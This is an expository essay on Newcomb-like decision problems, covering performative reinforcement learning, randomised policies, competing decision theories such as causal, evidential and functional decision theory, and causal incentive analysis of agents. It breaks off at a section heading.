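Reinforcement learning usually deals with many choices, rather than the single choice in Newcomb's problem. The usual model is a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how the current state and action determine the reward and the next state. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) define a Newcomblike decision process by letting the rewards and transitions also depend on the agent's policy π. They write the next state as T(s, a, π) and the reward as R(s, a, s′, π), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so we can ask what a committed one-boxer would get by taking both boxes once.

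The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may well do better in this experiment, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time. Now suppose a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of them, so trips take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully (the action slope), but not the effect of other drivers expecting it (the forecast slope).

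Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and a predictor whose forecast is "one-box" with the same probability p that the agent one-boxes. One-boxing pays 10 after that forecast and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing pays 5 more in either case. Under a fixed policy, one-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The value of the policy is

V(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

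Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever p is, yet the best policy is p = 1.

A Newcomblike decision process leaves out the nodes Θ and P and keeps only their combined effect on what happens. This makes it more general than a graph with a predictor, but it does not show why the environment depends on the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also models an environment that changes with the policy, and related work includes cases where nobody reads the policy. Basu and colleagues describe a bank whose lending rule gradually shifts the credit scores of future applicants, because the loans it grants affect how much capital people have. The policy affects the scores through its accumulated actions, so a bank that published one rule while following another would change the scores according to the rule it followed.

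### When randomising is best

Every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises, but this stops being true once the environment reads the policy. Bell and colleagues show this with Death in Damascus, a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his policy and chosen a city accordingly. The man dies if they end up in the same city.

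Let x be the probability that he goes to Aleppo. Death also goes to Aleppo with probability x, and the two draws are independent. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. Going to Aleppo therefore earns 10(1 − x) on average, staying earns 10x, and the policy is worth

V(x) = x × 10(1 − x) + (1 − x) × 10x = 20x(1 − x).

Both deterministic policies are worth 0. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5. The probability x enters the formula twice, through the man's action and through Death's forecast, so V is a curve and can peak between the two deterministic policies. In an ordinary decision process with one choice, x would enter only once, so V would be a straight line.

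In the asymmetric version, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Going to Aleppo now earns 5x + 10(1 − x), staying still earns 10x, and the value becomes

V(x) = 20x − 15x².

This peaks at x = 2/3, where the policy is worth about 6.67. Always going to Aleppo is worth 5, and a fair coin is worth 6.25.

At both of these peaks the two actions earn the same amount, so the action slope is zero, and the forecast slope is zero too. The slopes can also cancel each other without either being zero. Bell and colleagues give a problem in which the environment penalises any departure from even mixing. If p is the probability of the first action, both actions lose 100(p − 1/2)², and the first action also earns a bonus of 1. The value is

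V(p) = p − 100(p − 1/2)²,

which is highest at p = 101/200. At that point the first action is still better by a full unit, but taking it any more often would raise the penalty by more than the bonus is worth. An agent following the optimal policy thus takes an inferior action almost half the time, so the policy is not ratifiable. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* has a similar case. Always playing action b is the best response to the environment that this policy creates, but a policy that plays action a with probability 1/4 can earn more.

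Randomising can help even when the reader is an imperfect copy with no interest in catching the agent out. Cooper and colleagues describe two bank robbers, Dorothea and her twin Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and it counts as cooperation only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

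F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Cooper and colleagues show that this is what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea's expected utility is

V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

Always cooperating and always defecting are both worth about 2.08, while cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth about 2.19. The mixed policy does better because one defection among three simulations doesn't change the majority. An occasional defection hardly affects Theodora when p is near 1, but it still earns Dorothea 2 each time.

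### Why Bellman's equation fails

Standard methods for finding optimal policies rely on Bellman's optimality equation, which defines the best achievable value V* of each state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = maxₐ E[reward + γV*(s′)].

An agent does best from a state by taking the best action there and behaving optimally afterwards. This assumes that each action's value doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to take it.

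Bell and colleagues point out that the equation already fails in their version of Newcomb's problem. There is no later state to consider, so the equation sets the optimal value equal to the reward of the best action. Under the optimal policy of always one-boxing, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing would earn 15, so the equation requires a value of 15, but the policy is worth 10. The policy of always two-boxing satisfies the equation, since two-boxing then earns 5 and one-boxing would earn 0, but it is the worst policy available.

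The difficulty comes from maximising over actions, not from calculating values one step at a time. Fixing a policy also fixes the environment it produces, so we can evaluate any given policy in the normal way. Basu and colleagues do this with the familiar recursion, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, using the rewards and transitions that the policy induces. But we can't improve a policy one action at a time while assuming that the rest of the environment will stay the same.

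In problems with several states, the optimal policy can also depend on where the agent starts. Transparent Newcomb, for example, can be modelled with the states "before the forecast", "full box" and "empty box", a perfect predictor and no discounting. An agent that starts before the forecast does best with a policy that one-boxes on seeing a full box, which earns $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. An agent that starts in front of a full box does best by two-boxing, which earns $1,001,000. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy would be optimal from both starting points. An algorithm that works backwards from the last choice would select two-boxing at the full box, but the predictor never fills the box for an agent with that policy.

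### When no policy is best

Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process continuous if small changes in the policy produce only small changes in the transitions and rewards. Such a process always has a best policy. With finitely many states and actions, the policies form a closed and bounded set, and V is continuous on that set, so it reaches a maximum. Cooper and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their own decision problems.

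If the environment can jump, there may be no best policy. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads p exactly and fills the opaque box only if p is greater than 1/2. The value of a policy is then

- $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − p) if p > 1/2, and
- $1,000(1 − p) otherwise.

An agent that one-boxes 51% of the time expects $1,000,490, and one that one-boxes 50.1% of the time expects $1,000,499. The expected value keeps rising towards $1,000,500 as p, the probability of one-boxing, falls towards 1/2. At exactly 1/2, however, the box is empty and the value drops to $500, so no policy is optimal. If the predictor is changed to fill the box at exactly 1/2 as well, one-boxing with probability 1/2 becomes optimal.

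Researchers differ on whether a predictor like this is realistic. Bell and colleagues think that many real environments are continuous. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to work out the exact probabilities and would have to estimate them by running the code repeatedly, so the chance of each forecast would vary smoothly with p. Cooper and colleagues, however, consider it natural that such a predictor might compute the probabilities directly after a single run. This would be easy if the agent were an AI system that outputs a probability for each option before choosing among them.

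Sampling guarantees that a best policy exists, but that policy may still exploit the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's rule an odd number of times and forecasts the majority result. With three runs, the best policy one-boxes in all but about 1 case in 6,000, which gains only eight cents over always one-boxing. With 1,001 runs, the best policy one-boxes only about 57% of the time, and the gain is roughly $425. More runs make the forecast more sensitive to the agent's probability of one-boxing when that probability is near 1/2 and less sensitive everywhere else, so the agent can two-box more often before the forecast is likely to change.

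Other agents can also make an environment change abruptly. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) notes that when others choose their best response to a policy, their behaviour is often discontinuous, because a tiny change in the policy can switch them from one action to another. Splitting the effect of a policy change into two slopes requires more than continuity, because the slopes have to exist. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) therefore assumes that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy, which the version with brackets doesn't require.

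### If the reader sees the random seed

Randomising helps in Death in Damascus because Death knows the odds but not the outcome. If Death can also see the random seed, he knows which city the coin will select and waits there. Every policy in the original problem is then worth 0. In the asymmetric version, the value becomes 5x, where x is the probability of going to Aleppo, so the best policy is to always go to Aleppo, and the man gets 5 instead of 6.67.

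The same reasoning applies whenever the forecast depends only on the action the seed selects. A random policy's expected payoff is then the average of what its actions would earn as deterministic policies, weighted by their probabilities, so some deterministic policy is at least as good. This also removes the advantage of one-boxing 51% of the time, because the predictor leaves the box empty exactly when the agent will take both.

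Newcomb's problem with accuracy α is unaffected. An agent that one-boxes with probability p expects

p × αB + (1 − p)[(1 − α)B + b],

which is the same V(p) as before. Seeing the seed makes the forecast match the act more often, but the agent's payoff in this problem depends only on how often each forecast and each act occurs, not on whether they coincide. The accuracy threshold is therefore the same for both kinds of predictor.

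Bell and colleagues observe that a problem in which the agent can't randomise unpredictably can be treated as an ordinary Markov decision process. With a perfect predictor and their payoffs, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, so Bellman's equation holds and selects one-boxing. But these are the rewards for each act when nobody interferes. If an experimenter forced a committed one-boxer to take both boxes, the reward would be 15.

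The timing of the random draw also matters. Mandal considers systems that draw a policy at random at the start of each episode, in an environment that responds to the policy drawn and not to the odds of drawing it. If the man in Damascus tosses a coin to choose between the rules "always stay" and "always flee", and Death reads the chosen rule, the coin doesn't help him, because he has to toss it after Death has finished reading.

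Bell and colleagues regard a predictor that knows only the probabilities of an agent's actions as the more realistic case for AI, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly even when others know its source code. The predictor is limited to these probabilities only while the seed stays private. A program meets this condition if it draws on a physical source of randomness when it chooses, but not if it stores a fixed seed alongside its code.

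## Does the edge make one-boxing the right answer?

An agent with a one-boxing rule gets far more money on average than an agent with a two-boxing rule when the predictor reads the rule with 99% accuracy. Decision theorists can agree on this and still disagree about what the agent should do once the boxes are in front of it. Adding the policy-reading edge does not end the disagreement, because the graph doesn't specify which node the agent is choosing. If the agent is choosing its act D, a causal theorist takes both boxes whether or not the edge exists. If it is choosing its rule Π, the same causal reasoning favours one box, but only if the predictor's reading is downstream of Π.

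### Decision theories as queries

MacDermott and colleagues treat a decision theory as a recipe for calculating expected utility from a graph. Each recipe either conditions on a node or sets it, and the node is either the act or the rule. If O stands for whatever the agent observes before acting, the main recipes are:

- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** E[U | D = d, O = o]. The agent takes the act that would be the best news.
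- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** E[U | do(D = d), O = o]. The agent takes the act with the best effects.
- **Updateless EDT:** E[U | Π = π].
- **Updateless CDT:** E[U | do(Π = π)].
- **Functional decision theory (FDT):** also E[U | do(Π = π)], but in a logical-causal model, where setting Π changes the output of the agent's algorithm wherever it runs.

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because its rule specifies an act for each observation. The agent just doesn't use what it sees to judge which rule is best.

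In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant, so the observation O can be ignored. EDT one-boxes because conditioning on the decision D leaves the back-door path through the forecast open, while CDT two-boxes because setting D cuts that path. The updateless theories and FDT one-box because setting the policy Π, or conditioning on it, leaves open both paths from Π to the payoff, one through the act and one through the forecast.

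An evidential agent loses its reason for one-boxing if it already knows its own rule. Π is in the middle of the back-door path, so observing Π closes the path, and the act no longer gives the agent evidence about the forecast. (The rule has to leave some chance of either act, or there would be nothing to compare.) Philosophers call a similar argument the "tickle defence" of EDT: sophisticated agents can break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by introspecting their beliefs and desires, in which case EDT agrees with CDT. Some models of deliberation seem to show that this doesn't work, but Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that it does for deliberation properly understood. So even for an evidential agent, the edge favours one-boxing only while the agent is uncertain about its own rule.

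### The verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues apply the theories to three problems. They also add an "updateful" version of FDT, which they have not found in earlier work. This version keeps the logical-causal model but sets D and conditions on what the agent has observed. To make this possible, they reverse the arrow from Π to D, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
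|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the second box if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that conditions on seeing a full box closes every path through P, leaving a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. All three updateful theories therefore two-box. (One sentence in MacDermott and colleagues' text says that a causal theorist should one-box here, but this is a slip and the table is right.)

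With a 99% accurate predictor, agents that would two-box on seeing the million find the second box empty 99% of the time. Their expected payoff is $11,000, the same as for two-boxers in the ordinary problem.

An agent can instead follow the rule "take one box if the million is there, and otherwise take the thousand". It expects

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

This is $10 more than a one-boxer expects in the ordinary problem, because the agent can see when the predictor has wrongly left the box empty and take the $1,000.

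To get the $990,010, an agent has to choose a rule without conditioning on what it sees, because an agent that compares rules after seeing a full box will still prefer one that two-boxes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

Ignoring an observation can also stop an evidential agent from paying a blackmailer. Barnett discusses XOR Blackmail in an Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. An infallible forecaster finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent much more than $1,000. If the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both, he sends a letter demanding $1,000. An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because paying means there are no termites.

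In the graph, the termites and the forecast both have arrows into the letter. Conditioning on the letter therefore opens a path between the agent's rule and the termites, although neither affects the other. An updateless evidential agent doesn't condition on the letter, so the path stays closed. It refuses to pay, because termites are equally likely under either rule and a rule of paying loses $1,000 whenever the house has no termites. Causal and functional agents also refuse, because nothing they set affects the termites.

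### When the reading is not downstream of the rule

Updateless CDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem only because of the edge Π → Θ. Suppose we replace this edge with a common cause S, such as source code that the predictor reads and that someone later compiles into the agent's rule. The arrows are now S → Π and S → Θ. The forecast can be as accurate as before, but setting Π cuts the arrow S → Π and leaves the forecast unchanged. If S is equally likely to produce either rule, the values are as follows.

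| Calculation | One-boxing rule | Two-boxing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on Π, with the edge or the common cause | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Set Π, with the edge | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Set Π, with the common cause | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Updateless CDT now two-boxes, while updateless EDT still one-boxes. FDT also one-boxes if the logical model makes the forecast depend on the output of the agent's algorithm. The table of verdicts has two "defect" entries because the twins' rules share a cause in the physical graph of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, so a causal agent can't change its twin's behaviour by setting either its act or its rule.

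Many predictors that someone could realistically build have this common-cause structure. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes predictors that sort people into groups and use records of how each group has chosen. Suppose that 90% of one group one-box, 10% of an equally large group do, and the predictor forecasts each group's more common choice. It will be right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. A participant who doesn't know which choice is more common in their group should treat their own choice as evidence about it. EDT then values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000.

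EDT recommends one-boxing only if the participant can't tell what is in the opaque box. Neal criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If the contestant knows that such students nearly always two-box, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She is then in much the same position as someone who can see into the box, so EDT recommends two-boxing as well.

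Neal argues that two-boxing is right against predictors that base their forecast on a person's group, and updateless CDT also two-boxes in these cases. The group may affect both the person's rule and the forecast, but adopting a different rule wouldn't change their group. These examples therefore support two-boxing when the policy-reading edge is missing, but they don't settle what to do when it is present.

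The smoking lesion problem has a similar structure. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because the decision doesn't affect whether the agent has the lesion. In one of Neal's versions, the lesion affects the decision rule. Updateless CDT still recommends smoking, because setting Π doesn't change anything upstream of it. Updateless EDT recommends abstaining if the rule is evidence of the lesion. This is why Barnett prefers to intervene on policies instead of conditioning on them.

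*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* uses the difference between an edge and a common cause to score decision theories. A theory's score is a population's average utility when a policy-maker imposes the theory on all of it, perhaps through education. The paper proves that CDT scores at least as high as EDT if agents' beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. A predictor that responds to the theory violates the second condition. In Newcomb's problem, EDT then scores higher than CDT unless the forecast hardly responds to the theory, and the threshold is the same as for the best policy.

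### The case for taking both boxes

A two-boxer can accept all of these figures and still deny that they make one-boxing right. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has finished, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. The agent may wish it had been a predictable one-boxer, but it can now choose only which boxes to take. Choosing a rule before the predictor reads it is a different problem, with options the agent no longer has.

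We can see the force of this by drawing the decision rule as two nodes, Π₀ for the rule when the predictor reads it and Π₁ for the rule when the agent acts:

Π₀ → Θ → P, Π₀ → Π₁ → D.

An agent that deliberates after the reading can at most change Π₁, which has no path to the forecast. Setting Π₁ to "one-box" therefore costs $1,000, just as setting D to "one-box" does. The usual graph merges the earlier and later policy nodes into one, so do(Π = π) represents setting the policy before the predictor reads it. That calculation is right for a designer, but a two-boxer says it is wrong for an agent that starts thinking about the problem only after the reading.

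Neal makes this timing part of the definition of the problem. Participants must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has irrevocably filled the boxes, since anything they thought earlier might have influenced the prediction. They must also be free to change their minds.

Neal then tries to extend an intuition about smoking to Newcomb's problem through a series of cases. In the first, a lesion affects the desire to smoke, and nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. Next come the lesion that affects the decision rule, an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, and finally the standard problem. Neal challenges opponents of CDT to say at which step they stop agreeing with it. An updateless causal theorist can reply that nothing changes until a case includes a predictor whose forecast responds to the agent's own rule, and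 Neal's realistic version of the standard problem has no such predictor.

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent facing an empty box can no longer do anything to fill it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad theories, such as one where the predictor pays only agents who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that the payout in Newcomb's problem depends only on what the predictor expects an agent to decide, not on how the agent reaches that decision, so any agent can qualify for the money by predictably taking one box. They add that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute. A two-boxer can reply that an agent has to be predictable in this way before the prediction is made.

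### What precommitment shows

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent would gladly accept a binding commitment to one-box that takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast, but would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke that takes effect before any cancer spreads. Committing to one-box makes a full box much more likely, while committing not to smoke has no effect on the cancer. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to decisions, even though CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking for the same kind of reason.

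The edge explains why the offers differ in value, since the agent's rule affects the forecast but not the lesion. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent can do just as well without being offered a commitment if it acts as it would have committed itself to act, because a predictor that reads its rule will forecast this. A two-boxer can accept this as a reason to have such a disposition before the predictor reads the rule, but deny that it is a reason to one-box afterwards.

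The principle that agents should act as if they had made every commitment worth making is too strong anyway. Barnett shows this with an example whose set-up he credits to the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered interest last year gets a $100 discount. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. But suppose the agent can't remember whether it registered, and thinks the probability that it did is p. Joining now is worth

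$50p − $50(1 − p) = $100p − $50,

so it should join only if p is at least one half. Acting as though it had registered would not get it the discount.

Barnett's own theory, in which the agent chooses a policy, gives the same answer, because the agent's policy about joining has no effect on whether it registered last year. The argument from precommitment therefore applies only where the payoff depends on the rule the agent is now choosing. One-boxers say Newcomb's problem is such a case, because the predictor read that rule. Two-boxers say the predictor read Π₀, which the agent can't change now, just as the forgetful customer can't change last year's registration.

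A commenter on the online post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* raises a related objection to thought experiments in which FDT agents do better than causal ones. These experiments let the agent "decide to follow FDT", which would bind it in advance, but exclude every other way a causal agent could bind itself. A causal agent that could also adopt a binding resolution before the reading would do so and get the million. The comparison then shows the value of being able to commit early, which causal theorists don't dispute.

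### Deciding before the prediction

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argued that causal decision theorists should one-box. He separates an act from the decision that causes it and gives the decision its own node in the graph. The decision is a mental state that combines beliefs, desires and an intention. If the predictor detects this state, the decision causes both the act and the forecast, so an agent that evaluates the decision by its effects will decide to one-box.

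Spohn develops the argument with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scanner finds, at midnight, that they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. Nothing the person does after midnight affects the reward. If they leave the decision until noon, they have no reason to drink, and if they foresee this, they can't form the intention. But if they decide before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 easily outweighs a few hours of sickness. Spohn says that being decided in this sense includes refusing to reconsider, so the person drinks the toxin at noon without further thought.

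Spohn's decision node corresponds to Π, and its arrow to the prediction corresponds to the policy-reading edge. He contrasts his graph with one by Ellery Eells, in which an unknown factor X separately influences the prediction and the agent's decision. The decision doesn't influence the prediction in Eells's graph, and Spohn agrees that two-boxing is right there. He draws the same contrast with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, a rational person should avoid having it, and so not smoke.

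The paper explains how this fits with ordinary causal graphs, which contain acts but not decisions. When Spohn removes the decision node, he replaces it with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow runs backwards in time, but it means that the decision causes both the act and the prediction, not that the act causes the prediction. It lets an agent choosing an act take account of everything its decision affects. A standard causal theorist leaves this arrow out and so treats the prediction as independent of the choice.

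However, the agent in Newcomb's problem seems to decide only after the prediction. Spohn answers that it may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when it deliberates. He compares this to a belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people can hold for years without thinking about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of the toxin puzzle, where the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision. Neal objects that Spohn's answer conflicts with common sense, because people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different conclusion.

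Spohn treats the nodes Π₀ and Π₁ as the same decision, while Neal insists that they can differ. Neal's objection is convincing for people who change their minds between the reading and the choice. It is weaker for a deterministic program whose code and inputs stay the same, because when the program deliberates later, it just runs what the predictor has already read. But someone could accept that Π₀ and Π₁ are identical in such a program and still deny that the program chooses Π₀ when it runs.

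### Choosing policies with causal decision theory

Barnett gives up the assumption that an agent chooses only an act. In his "policy-based causal decision theory", the agent values an act a in a decision problem by the causal effects of being the kind of agent that takes a in that problem:

EU(a) = Σₒ Pr(o | do(Π = "take a in this problem")) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. This is close to MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT, and it gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem. Barnett replies to two forms of the two-boxer's complaint.

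One objection to Barnett's theory is that agents can't choose their policies. Barnett answers that a policy is a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem to an act, so anyone free to choose an act in one problem is free to choose among the policies that differ on that problem. Another objection is that evaluating policies changes the question. Barnett answers that his theory still recommends an act in the problem at hand and changes only how the agent evaluates it.

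These replies show that a causal agent can consistently choose a policy, but they don't show that it should count the policy's effect on the forecast. Barnett concedes that a supporter of CDT could accept his point about control and still regard such effects as irrelevant to the decision. Someone who thinks only the effects of an act matter will reject his formula, even though every arrow in it represents a physical influence.

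Barnett also gets a different result for twins than MacDermott and colleagues do, from nearly the same theory. Their updateless CDT defects, whereas Barnett wants the twins to cooperate. He reads the problem as stipulating that the other twin will have the same decision procedure as the agent, whatever that turns out to be, which puts the twin's procedure downstream of the agent's policy. They therefore disagree about what setting a policy would change, and both would need to specify the intervention to settle it.

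Aryal and colleagues make a similar assumption when they describe their program, which one-boxes when the predictor is accurate enough. They say that it does so for the correct reason, and that an evidential agent would do the same for a different reason. Whether the program's reason is the correct one depends on whether a rational agent should choose policies.

### Functional decision theory and its critics

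FDT uses a logical-causal model, so it doesn't require the twin or the predictor to be physically downstream of the agent's rule. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, that FDT avoids counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

No known experiment tests for logical edges, which is a problem for FDT in particular. An evidential agent can watch similar agents and record what they observe, do and receive. A causal agent can learn from an experiment that assigns acts at random, and an updateless causal agent from one that assigns rules at random. MacDermott and colleagues point out that FDT has no comparable procedure and would need something like a formal theory of logical causation to get one.

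MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT can adequately replace FDT for most purposes. It gives the same verdicts as FDT in all three of their problems and needs only observed correlations, if the agent can observe rules as well as acts. They think the two theories differ only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But those are the cases in which an agent would need to know whether a correlation with its rule comes from a predictor reading the rule or from a lesion.

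Barnett objects that the hypothetical situations an FDT agent considers are logically impossible. If the agent's decision function actually outputs a, then to evaluate b the agent has to suppose that the same function, given the same input, outputs b. This contradicts a mathematical truth, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The agent could therefore "prove" that b would lead to an arbitrarily good outcome, and FDT could recommend any act.

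Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, since people reason successfully about mathematical claims whose truth they don't know. Barnett grants this for the sake of argument, and notes that philosophers also lack an agreed analysis of causation but don't usually treat that as fatal to CDT. But he thinks the problem is a sign that FDT asks the wrong question. An agent can avoid the contradiction by supposing instead that it had a different decision procedure, which is false but possible. It then needs to know which predictors and copies would have changed along with the procedure.

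Neal raises a dilemma about predictors that use categories. These predictors don't model anyone's decision function, so perhaps an FDT agent should two-box against them. But then it will usually leave with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with a million, and FDT's supporters can no longer use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT. Alternatively, the agent might reason that the predictor's records come from people with decision functions like its own, and imagine that they would have chosen differently too. Neal finds this extravagant. A defender of FDT can accept the first option and say that ending up poorer counts against a theory only when the predictor responds to the agent's decision. This is weaker than claiming that FDT agents always end up richer, and it requires a way to tell which predictors respond to the decision.

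FDT has also had a mixed reception among academic philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. He published his report to explain why he thinks the theory is wrong and why it has struggled to gain acceptance. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by another academic philosopher, is also largely negative. One reason for the resistance is Transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see what is in the boxes. Neal notes that supporters of both EDT and CDT widely consider two-boxing rational in this case, whereas an FDT agent who sees the million takes only that and leaves the thousand dollars.

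### A causal agent that might be the simulation

Neal thinks that CDT recommends one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that a predictor can only be that accurate about human participants by simulating their thoughts in detail. If functionalism is right, and having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, the simulation is conscious too, so someone thinking about the boxes can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one.

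If they are the simulation, their act has an ordinary causal effect on the contents of the box. Let s be the probability they give to being the simulation, and suppose that in either case they care only about how much money the real participant gets. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if they are the simulation and costs $1,000 if they are real. A causal agent should therefore one-box if

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

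which holds whenever s is greater than about 0.001. The agent never has to choose a rule or set an algorithm's output. It considers only the effects of its act, but it is uncertain where in the graph that act is: at D, or at the simulated act D′ that determines the forecast.

The argument does not cover every policy-reading edge. A predictor might analyse an agent's code without running anything that the agent could mistake for itself. The prediction would still be downstream of Π, so updateless CDT would one-box. An ordinary causal agent would two-box, because it would have no reason to think it was inside the predictor. Neal leaves open whether there is any middle ground between predictions from categories and conscious simulations, saying that this is hard to tell because we understand consciousness poorly.

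## What happens to the analysis of an agent's incentives?

People who build or oversee an AI system want to know what it will try to find out and what it will try to change. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to answer this from an influence diagram alone, without knowing the probabilities or payoffs. Its tests trace the effects of the agent's action, so they miss the additional effects that the agent's decision rule has when a predictor reads it.

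### The standard tests

The tests apply to diagrams with a single decision D and assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, one that maximises expected utility.

A variable X has value of information if the agent could expect more utility by observing X before choosing. To test for this, we draw an arrow from X to the agent's decision D if there isn't one already, and suppose we know D and everything else the agent observes. X passes if an open path connects it to a utility node downstream of D. The test excludes variables that D affects, since the agent can't observe them before it chooses.

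A variable X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, intervening on X would sometimes change the decision D. To check for one, we delete the arrows into D from observations that have no value of information, then look for a directed path from X to D.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's grades, and gender affects neither. Race has a response incentive, because a student of another race might have gone to another school and received a different prediction. But race has no value of information, because it adds nothing about grades when the program already has the school as an input. If the university hides the school from the program, race has value of information but no response incentive.

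The remaining two notions concern control. A variable has value of control if the agent would benefit from deciding how it behaves, whether or not the agent can. The agent has an instrumental control incentive for the variable if it can also affect its utility by influencing that variable. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. He would benefit from controlling the weather because it affects his grass, but he has no instrumental control incentive for it because his sprinkler doesn't affect the weather. He does have one for the grass, which the sprinkler waters.

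The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive splits the effects of a decision in two. Let U(X_d) be the utility if X behaves as it would after some act d, while everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U(X_d) | O = o] ≠ E[U | O = o],

where O is what the agent observes. The graphical test is simply whether there is a directed path D → X → U.

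Everitt and colleagues prove that each test is sound and complete, meaning that a variable passes exactly when some choice of probabilities and payoffs for the graph produces the incentive. Without its mechanism nodes, the diagram of Newcomb's problem is D → U ← P, and the tests give the following results for the forecast P.

| Notion | What the test looks for | Result for P |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | An open path from P to U, given D and other observations | Possible |
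| Response incentive | A directed path from P to D | None |
| Value of control | A directed path from P to U | Possible |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from D through P to U | None |

"Possible" means only that some payoffs would produce the incentive. With Newcomb's payoffs, the agent would benefit from choosing the forecast. But seeing the forecast is worth nothing to an agent that treats it as fixed, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast is. According to this analysis, an optimal agent takes both boxes and has no incentive to influence the forecast.

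### The path that the tests miss

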